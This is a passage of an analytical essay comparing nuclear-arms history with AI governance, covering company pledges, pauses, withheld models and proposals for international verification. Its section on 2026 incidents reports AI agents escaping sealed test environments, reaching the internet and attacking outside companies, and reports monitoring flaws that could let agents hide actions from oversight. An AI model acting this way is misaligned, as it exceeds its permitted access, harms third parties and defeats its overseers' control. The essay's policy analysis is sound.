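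Her rules for choosing works made a favourable result likely, because a scholar who thinks nuclear history has nothing to teach about AI will seldom study a nuclear case and then base recommendations on it. The review is therefore good evidence of how scholars use the comparison, but weaker evidence that they should use it.

### Companies instead of states

In 1963 three governments could stop atmospheric testing because nobody else in their countries had bombs to test. Companies such as DuPont ran some American bomb plants, but the government owned the plants and the companies worked under contract. The most capable AI models mostly come from frontier developers, companies that raise their own money and largely decide for themselves what to release. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous races, one among a handful of companies and one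 between two superpowers. Even if the two governments agreed to slow down, their companies would still have reasons to race each other, and each government would have to restrain its own companies before the other could put much trust in its promise.

This makes the lessons from nuclear treaties less relevant to AI and those from the domestic fight over the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 more relevant. LaRoche and Panda (2026) likewise argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

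War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Voters choose the president and Congress can impeach him, but an AI executive answers to investors. Ivo Daalder goes further in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, asking why governments leave the most powerful AI almost entirely unregulated if the head of Anthropic, a frontier developer, compares it to weaponizable nuclear material.

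The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the US government the owner of all fissile material in the country, and Congress allowed private ownership, under licence, only in 1964. A government that wanted similar control over AI would have to take from companies something they already own and sell.

### Wide use and easy copying

AI Frontiers argues that the nuclear analogy is a flawed basis for policy because AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear technology has a few main uses, while a single AI model can tutor students, write software and look for weaknesses in a power grid's computers. A bargain like the one in the non-proliferation treaty would be hard to draft for AI, because the same model may have both peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments would also have less to offer, since companies already sell AI widely.

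One nuclear-era argument against relying on simple inspection applies even more strongly to AI, however. In 1946 Acheson's consultants rejected simple inspection because inspectors would have had to judge what a reactor's owners meant to do with its plutonium. An AI inspector would have to judge the intentions of millions of users.

Copying is a bigger difference between AI and nuclear technology. If a thief takes eight kilograms of plutonium from a store, the accounts will show the loss. But a thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, without removing the original, so the theft may go unnoticed. The thief can then make more copies at almost no cost. Nuclear-style accounting is therefore of little use once a model exists. Some scholars favour tracking compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI, much as governments track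 fissile material. Sastry and colleagues support this approach but concede, by Hatz's account, that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that released weights could undermine the controls.

AI models are easy to copy, which makes the physicists' experience of 1939 more relevant. Once one laboratory publishes a powerful model, other laboratories can no longer withhold it, just as physicists at Columbia could not keep a result secret after Joliot had published it. But anyone who obtains a model still needs chips to run it.

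The American military tries to keep its nuclear weapons safe, secure and under its control, a goal it calls surety, while AI companies make money by spreading their products widely. War on the Rocks describes two company decisions from 2026 that narrowed this difference a little. Anthropic at first shared its Claude Mythos 5 model only with trusted users, so they could fix security weaknesses, and OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model.

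### Disputed risks and no Hiroshima

The bombings of August 1945 showed that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but people still disagree about whether and how AI could cause a catastrophe. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the *Foreign Affairs* article, emphasises that no event comparable to Hiroshima has turned fear of AI into political pressure.

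Events in 2026 settled part of the disagreement. That July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment meant to be sealed. According to War on the Rocks, the agents set up an unsanctioned message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, found a way onto the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information that would help them complete their task. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment three times and attacked real companies. Daalder thinks that what was once theoretical has now happened. But the *Foreign Affairs* article, in Minval's version, says these incidents probably won't sustain pressure for lasting oversight, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale damage.

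Both views are reasonable. The incidents show that AI agents can attack outsiders without being told to, but they don't show that later systems could kill millions. The Bravo test of 1954, whose fallout killed a Japanese fisherman, may be a closer parallel than Hiroshima. The ban on atmospheric tests still took another nine years, even though fallout was getting into children's milk, a more personal worry than any the AI incidents have given the public.

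AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which makes a sweeping agreement less likely but may also have some benefit. Hiroshima made the bomb a top priority for Stalin, and a frightening demonstration of AI could likewise make governments more eager to have it first. That risk strengthens Bohr's argument for talking to a rival before the weapon exists.

Experts disagree about AI today, much as Fermi and Szilard differed in 1939 over how seriously to take a chain reaction. This also makes the present more like 1939 than the early 1960s, when scientists could measure the fallout. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warns that treating AI as equivalent to a nuclear attack may repeat the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. AI could do harm on many scales, and rules aimed only at preventing extinction might miss most of that harm.

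### No natural stopping point

A state gains little from enlarging its nuclear arsenal past a certain size. In the 1960s, Pentagon analysts estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads exploding over the Soviet Union would destroy about 76 percent of its industry, and 800 about 77 percent. A state with enough weapons to survive a surprise attack and retaliate can therefore accept a limit without losing much.

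AI may have no such plateau. A better model could help its owner in war, business and research, including research on the next model, so a country that accepted a limit might fall further behind every year. Kluth writes in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that deterrence stabilized the Cold War, whereas nothing about AI is stable. If so, the mutual vulnerability that may have helped the non-proliferation treaty is a poor precedent for AI.

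Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a substitute called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hatz describes in her review. States would hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, because rivals could attack the infrastructure it depends on. This partly reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which is most stable when neither side can destroy the other's weapons. The scheme works only if each side can notice in time that its rival is getting close and can wreck the rival's AI.

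AI may still have a plateau, since progress could slow or followers could catch up cheaply. The nuclear plateau also did not stop the United States from having more than 31,000 warheads in 1965, far more than these estimates could justify. No country had a secure retaliatory force in 1946, so in this respect AI resembles the period of the Baruch Plan more than that of the non-proliferation treaty.

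### The *Foreign Affairs* critique and Hatz's reply

The *Foreign Affairs* article also questions whether the nuclear system is worth copying. In Minval's version, it argues that pressure from the superpowers, cost and domestic politics often did more than international institutions to keep the bomb from spreading. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure. Israel bombed Iraqi and Syrian plants. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to withstand pressure, and got the bomb.

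Some of these examples are weaker than others. The article attributes Sweden's decision to cost, but public opposition also mattered. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor did not prevent Iraq's later secret programme, but the institutions' inspectors missed that programme, so the example hardly supports the case for the institutions.

The article also attributes much of the 81 years without nuclear war to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officers planned an invasion without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear forces on the island. A Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that escorted it home carried nuclear weapons.

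Eighty-one years without nuclear war are only weak evidence that the system for governing nuclear weapons was safe. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 44 percent (0.99^81). At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, it would have been about 92 percent. The outcome is therefore only about twice as likely under the safer system, and a system with a 1 percent yearly risk would be a bad model for governing AI.

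Nuclear governance is also still unsettled. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including with tactical weapons they consider more usable. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, observes that analogies to arms control returned in discussions of AI after several of the treaties had collapsed.

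Even if AI were as easy to track as plutonium, a system modelled on nuclear governance would not stop a determined government and might need luck to prevent disaster. Since AI is harder to track, such a system would probably do worse.

Hatz, writing a year before the *Foreign Affairs* article, answered only the objection that nuclear technology and AI differ. She argues that the differences don't make the comparison useless, because it is worth knowing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true, and the *Foreign Affairs* article agrees that history can be a useful starting point. Her reply also covers some nuclear failures, since the failure of the Baruch Plan can serve as a warning.

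Hatz's argument for using the comparison works better for scholars than for politicians. Politicians who call for an AI inspection agency usually want to create one, rather than to learn why that would be difficult. Borrowing nuclear concepts is also risky if luck makes the nuclear record look better than it should, because a plan that relies on deterrence between AI powers may depend on the same luck. Almost any comparison would pass Hatz's test, since we would also learn something from seeing where AI differs from aviation or medicine, and she doesn't show that we learn more from nuclear history.

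### Learning from one case

The nuclear age happened only once, but this limits some lessons more than others. At least twenty governments have considered getting the bomb, so scholars can compare France with Canada, or South Korea with Sweden. These cases aren't fully independent, because the same two superpowers influenced nearly all of them, but they allow much better comparisons than a single case would. But only one pair of superpowers has gone through a nuclear arms race from the beginning, and only one plan for international ownership reached serious negotiations. Stalin's resolve and American reluctance were each probably enough to defeat that plan, but because both were present, its failure can't show what would have happened with only one of them. The nuclear lessons about American rivalry with China rest largely on this one US-Soviet case.

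Historians also know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones, so they are tempted to explain events by what Americans did. Someone who has read only the American records is more likely to blame Baruch for the failure of the Baruch Plan. People who advise Washington face the same temptation, because Washington can change only American decisions.

Nuclear history is varied enough to offer a precedent for almost any policy. War on the Rocks notes that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Belfield used the same project to argue against racing, because Germany turned out not to be racing. According to Digi24, he has since proposed letting only countries with adequate domestic regulation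 hold powerful AI chips, on the model of the non-proliferation treaty. Any of these precedents might be apt, but anyone who cites the Manhattan Project as a model should explain why Belfield's reading of it doesn't apply.

One way to choose more fairly which nuclear episodes to compare with AI is to ask what made each turn out as it did, and whether AI has that feature. The test ban worked because instruments could detect a forbidden explosion from another country. The non-proliferation treaty relied on a scarce material that inspectors could count. AI has at best a partial equivalent in its chips. The arguments of 1939 and 1946 needed only a useful technology, an uncertain danger and rivals who distrusted each other, and AI has all of these. Hatz finds that recent studies have nevertheless moved from the 1940s towards the later treaties and inspections, perhaps because AI has advanced. The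 earlier, less successful years are probably the closer match, although the later period makes sense for scholars looking for institutions that worked.

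## Codes, pledges and pauses among AI developers

AI developers have tried many of the same voluntary measures as the early nuclear physicists, including codes of ethics, pledges, withheld results and temporary halts. Some have required companies to spend time and money, but there is little sign that they have slowed the field as a whole.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 more than 100 researchers and other experts met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to agree on principles for AI. According to Wikipedia's *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed the resulting list of 23 principles. The signatories included Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. The fifth principle in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, headed "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid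 corner-cutting on safety standards."

Despite its heading, this principle doesn't require anyone to slow down. Companies could race as fast as they liked if nobody cut corners, and each signer could decide what counted as cutting corners. Rotblat's oath for scientists had the same weakness. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, explained that companies would be tempted to cut corners because the first team to make a breakthrough would get the money, prestige and market power.

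In 2023 an open letter called for a pause. Musk signed it, but many industry leaders disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and none of the leading companies stopped training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people much or to act coherently in the world. He may be right, but companies also had much less revenue to lose from a pause then.

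### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the promise as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. In October 2024 Anthropic reaffirmed its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Amodei later said in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series* that, "fingers crossed", the company's commitments had held up pretty well. Anthropic's models were still at the second of its safety levels at the time, so the pledge had probably not restricted the company much yet.

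On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge.

| | Before | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to delay a model | Whenever its safeguards are inadequate | When it clearly leads, or when all close rivals have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
| Most demanding safeguards | Commitments for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

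Anthropic explained the change in the new text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before the promise had been tested.

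Anthropic's new promise to delay covers two situations. In the first, it has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs. In terms of the payoff model for the hydrogen bomb, Anthropic would lose little by holding back alone in the first situation, and its rivals would already be showing restraint in the second.

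This leaves out the most likely situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor. Amodei himself wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second condition is also stricter than the one the nuclear powers applied to their testing halt. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain continued the halt for a year and a half after France began testing.

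In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. In GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, AI governance researchers describe their first reaction as "rather negative", though they stress that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

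Anthropic is right that pausing alone could put less careful companies ahead. But any company could make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. A promise that lapses when rivals continue also gives those rivals little reason to stop. Rivals would also need to keep checking what the promise was, because Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026.

### Withheld models

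A company can also withhold a finished model. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator it feared people would misuse, and released the full version nine months later.

Anthropic had stronger grounds in 2026 for withholding Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computers. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion that the head of the National Security Agency had confirmed that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as later saying that Anthropic held the model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The size of the lost lead is his own estimate, but outsiders could see that the model was not on general sale.

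Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Withholding a model is like withholding a physics paper in some ways, but a mistaken release is easier to reverse. Joliot could not take back his results once *Nature* had printed them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Mythos and a scaled-back version called Fable 5. Anthropic had little choice, since the US government had barred foreigners from using the models through export controls.

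Withholding a model can also be useful without every rival joining in. Anthropic gave trusted users of Mythos a head start, which helped only as long as no attacker had a comparable model. Miotti points out that without government intervention, nobody can stop another company or country from rushing ahead, so he wants an international ban on superintelligence.

### The July letter and Amodei's essay

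In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, the use of AI to build better AI. The signers gave much the same reason as Anthropic had in February, but concluded that governments should step in.

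In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed that companies first let in outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries then coordinate their pace, and that other countries, including China, eventually join. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and it promised to do so. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that the evaluators were to have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff.

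Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators as well. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg was less keen. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns. Agreeing with an essay is easy, but the promise to admit evaluators is more useful because the evaluators will know whether the companies keep it.

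In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the industry should not regulate itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but his complaint was mainly about who decides.

Coordination may also be illegal. On 18 September four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's company) and Google, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down, which would give customers less for their money. Their lawyers built the complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that coordination would need a waiver from antitrust law, while Altman had said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down by itself.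 If they are right, American law forbids the coordinated restraint that Anthropic considers necessary but allows unilateral restraint, which it considers ineffective. Szilard faced no lawsuit over his 1939 pact, which failed for several other reasons.

The companies could not count on the government either. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures may make companies more careful, but don't limit how fast companies develop AI. By the end of November there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according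 to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

### What the companies stopped

Companies did halt some of their work in 2026.

| Month | Company | Trigger | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Unintended behaviour by its agents, including the attack on Hugging Face | Training of GPT-6 Astra | Just over two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | A research model got onto the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
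| November | Anthropic | No incident, according to Amodei | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, soon after the first pause. It also held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, dates the restart to 28 August, but The Indian Express still described the run as on hold in mid-September.

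Reports differ on when the second pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to 2 September, and the Press Trust of India dates it to 20 September. The later date is more plausible because OpenAI announced the pause around 25 September. If it is correct, the pause lasted at most eleven days.

OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume training. During the pause, it cut its training systems off from the internet, as described in its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the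 weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI paused twice, both times to make repairs after an accident. It didn't ask its rivals to stop, and it resumed when it was satisfied with its own defences. Amodei, by contrast, presented Anthropic's delay as part of slowing the field. He announced it on 30 November in a second essay, which said that Anthropic now required better security and alignment (making a model act in line with human intentions) before training its next generation of models. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and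 security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time.

Anthropic promised less in its written policy in February than in 2023, but in November it delayed a model even though, as far as outsiders can tell, the policy did not require it to. A company that wants freedom to decide may still use it cautiously, but outsiders have no good way to check whether it has. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training start. The best evidence of a delay is the company's statement to investors in October that it had delayed training by more than a month, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. By contrast, when the United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958, each had instruments that could detect a large test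 by the other.

There is little evidence that rivals slowed down either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay and probably during OpenAI's second pause. It released two more models on 9 November. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Companies prepare releases months ahead, so these dates can't show whether anyone has slowed the research behind later models.

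The overall pace of development matters more than any single delay. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At double speed, a company that stopped for six weeks would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. Anthropic's delay is better understood as extra time to secure one model than as a slowdown of the company.

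According to Ya Libnan, many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

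### Limits that a law could enforce

In his second essay, Amodei mainly asked Congress for rules, because he thought only a law could make every company comply. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself and the power to block dangerous models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit big companies because small ones can't afford to follow them. That risk is real but depends a lot on which companies the law covers. Amodei wanted it to cover only those at or near the frontier and left the exact boundary to the regulator.

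On the same day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how much more intelligent than humans an AI may become. A company would have to prove its safeguards at one level before moving to the next. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that companies calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Nuclear negotiators could at least agree on what a warhead was. Pachocki's admission appears in UA.News's longer Chinese version, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, which also notes that OpenAI did not explain what should happen to a company that breaks the limit.

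### Szilard, control rods and Truman

Amodei has often looked to nuclear history. He recommends Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, according to Minval. The comparison partly holds, since Amodei, like Szilard, wants restraint but does not want a dictatorship to develop the technology first. Some of his critics also suspect a financial motive, as British physicists did with Szilard, and read his first essay as marketing before a share sale. Anthropic went public on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay, and raised about $81 billion. But unlike Szilard, who could only ask other physicists to hold back, Amodei runs one of the leading companies and can delay its models himself.

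After reading Rhodes's book, the computer scientist Boaz Barak expressed scepticism about pauses in Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), arguing that a technology becomes cheaper and easier to build over time. He thinks that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, but that several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. He expects a pause in AI to have a similar effect, though he thinks the first developers' choices can matter a great deal. This is a good argument against expecting a pause to prevent AI, but it is weaker against a pause meant to gain time for safety work, since even in Barak's example a delay of several years would have kept the bomb from being used on Hiroshima.

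Amodei also compares one of his proposals to a reactor's control rod. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work. The comparison is slightly off, because a control rod absorbs neutrons so that each fission causes fewer further fissions. Amodei's rule would put more time between generations, limiting them to about four to six a year however fast the AI worked, but it would not reduce how much each model improves on the last.

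Delayed neutrons are a closer parallel, because without them a reactor's power could change too quickly for anyone to move a control rod in time. Amodei's rule would likewise give people time to study a model before it helped to build another. Unlike delayed neutrons, which are a fact of physics, a waiting period works only if companies obey it.

Alberto compares the dispute between the AI companies and the politicians to Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman, seeing in both a conflict between experts who are afraid and governments that are not. Truman could ignore Oppenheimer because the government owned the bomb. The government does not own Anthropic's models, so Trump can refuse to slow the industry but cannot easily make Anthropic train a model sooner than it wants to.

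### Leaving a company and leaving Los Alamos

AI employees have more freedom to object than the scientists of the Manhattan Project had. Secrecy rules silenced Rotblat when he left Los Alamos and kept Szilard's petition from the public. In 2026 AI employees published their letter, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused the company, and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of gambling with people's lives. Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation helped bring worries about AI safety into the mainstream.

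Anthropic has also promised in its policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. These promises will matter most when an employee has something very damaging to reveal, which is also when a company will be most tempted to break them.

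Employees can influence companies by choosing where to work. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice merely to fit in. A physicist at Los Alamos had no comparable choice, since the only other bomb projects belonged to foreign governments.

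Still, an engineer who leaves one frontier developer for another may do the same work there, so such moves affect a company's reputation more than the pace of AI. A large group that refused to do certain work would have more effect, as the Göttingen physicists might have had if West Germany had started a bomb programme. But this pressure depends on companies needing their staff. Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and if AI takes over more of the research as well, employees who refuse will become easier to replace.

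## Racing, trust and agreement between governments on AI

A company that delays its next model cannot make its competitors wait, and an American law that slowed every American company would still not cover developers in China. Only governments can deal with the international part of the problem. People who look to nuclear history mostly recommend one of four policies: a state-directed race, mutual deterrence, international control of AI, or small steps to avoid misunderstandings.

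### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led race in 2024, in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to reach superintelligence so quickly that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He therefore predicts that the US government will take charge of AI development in some form by 2027 or 2028. The companies might work for the government under contract, as Boeing does, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint project, so it would not have to nationalise them. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

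Aschenbrenner argues that a start-up cannot keep its model weights from Chinese spies, so its lead would vanish as soon as they stole the weights. He also thinks no chief executive should command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. In his view, competing companies would be afraid to slow down at the most dangerous moment. A single project with a clear lead could, for instance, postpone a training run by three months if its safety tests gave ambiguous results.

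In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a new Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at all kinds of mental work. The commission proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies.

Nuclear history best supports the argument about command, since no nuclear power lets a private company own a finished bomb. It supports the argument about security less well, because Klaus Fuchs spied at Los Alamos, a government laboratory. The argument about safety depends on leaders slowing down once they are ahead, which American leaders did not do in 1944 or 1961.

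The main objection to an American crash project on AI is that China would respond. If a few months' lead could be decisive, the project would give Chinese leaders a strong reason to start their own or to sabotage the American one. Aschenbrenner thinks China will probably race anyway once it sees what AI can do. He may be right, but in 1942 Americans were just as sure that Germany was racing to build an atomic bomb, and they were mistaken.

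He also expected that a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, would get the US government involved. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but by the end of November the government had responded mainly with a voluntary accord. His timetable has up to two years left.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rejected a new Manhattan Project for AI, partly because rivals would notice a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which fear of sabotage keeps each state from trying to dominate the others.

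This kind of deterrence requires no treaty and very little trust. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers already more or less deter each other this way, because each can disrupt the others' computer systems. They want governments to make this deterrence more stable by saying in advance what they would not tolerate and building data centres away from cities. The threat of sabotage might also make states more willing to accept inspections, since a state that fears sabotage has a reason to show that its project is harmless.

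But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss. A government that sabotages a rival's AI project has to act earlier, based on an estimate of how far the rival has got, and governments have often been bad at such estimates. As a recent example, Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, writes in War on the Rocks (2026) that in the spring of 2026 Washington and Beijing came close to war over intelligence that an AI had produced and that turned out to be false.

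Suppose each of two governments has a 2 percent chance every year of wrongly deciding that the other has crossed the line. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of them attacks by mistake is about 33 percent (1 − 0.98^20). The victim might then strike back with ordinary weapons. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and a developer with a hidden copy of its model weights would not have to train the model again.

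### An IAEA for AI, or a ban

Supporters of international control think each side will keep building dangerous AI until a binding agreement removes its reason to race. Some, such as Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, want a ban on superintelligence, while others want an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people in AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA works inside countries to check that civilian nuclear material stays civilian. Arms treaties between rivals have separate arrangements that let each side check that the other is keeping to a shared limit.

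The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers exempted themselves. The United States and China are the countries most likely to build dangerous AI, so an AI agency modeled on the IAEA could end up inspecting other countries while exempting these two.

A better precedent for those two may be the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Soviet inspectors monitored a factory in Utah, and American inspectors monitored one in Russia. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University compares this arrangement with the IAEA and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, while the chemical weapons body has about 100 international officials for the task.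 The centre expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through the agency's tools one at a time, which seems more useful than asking whether to copy the whole institution.

A plan modelled on Baruch's would go further and let only an international laboratory train the largest models. As in 1946, inspectors would not have to guess anyone's intentions, because any other large training run would be a violation. A complete ban on such runs would be equally clear and would need no laboratory, but everyone would lose the benefits of the models. Both plans also face the sequencing problem of 1946, because the leading country would have to give up its lead before it could be sure others were not cheating.

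IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* sees a lack of political will as a bigger obstacle than any technical one. It notes that New START did not open all of either arsenal to inspection, and suggests that countries submit only the AI models most likely to be dangerous. Governments would find this much easier to accept, but each would decide which models to submit, much as Iraq decided which sites to declare in the 1980s while it worked secretly on nuclear weapons at others.

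### Daley's case of declared training runs

Mark Daley, whose warning about AI drew on the 1963 inspection dispute, also worked through an example of an agreement that asks for much less than a ban. The United States and China both continue developing AI, but promise to tell each other in advance about any training run that will use more than a set amount of computation on covered chips. The agreement forbids any run above that threshold that is undeclared or unmonitored.

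National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of big computing clusters to keep records that they cannot secretly alter. A joint secretariat would receive narrow reports of chip use and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, the secretariat could ask for limited access to a site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

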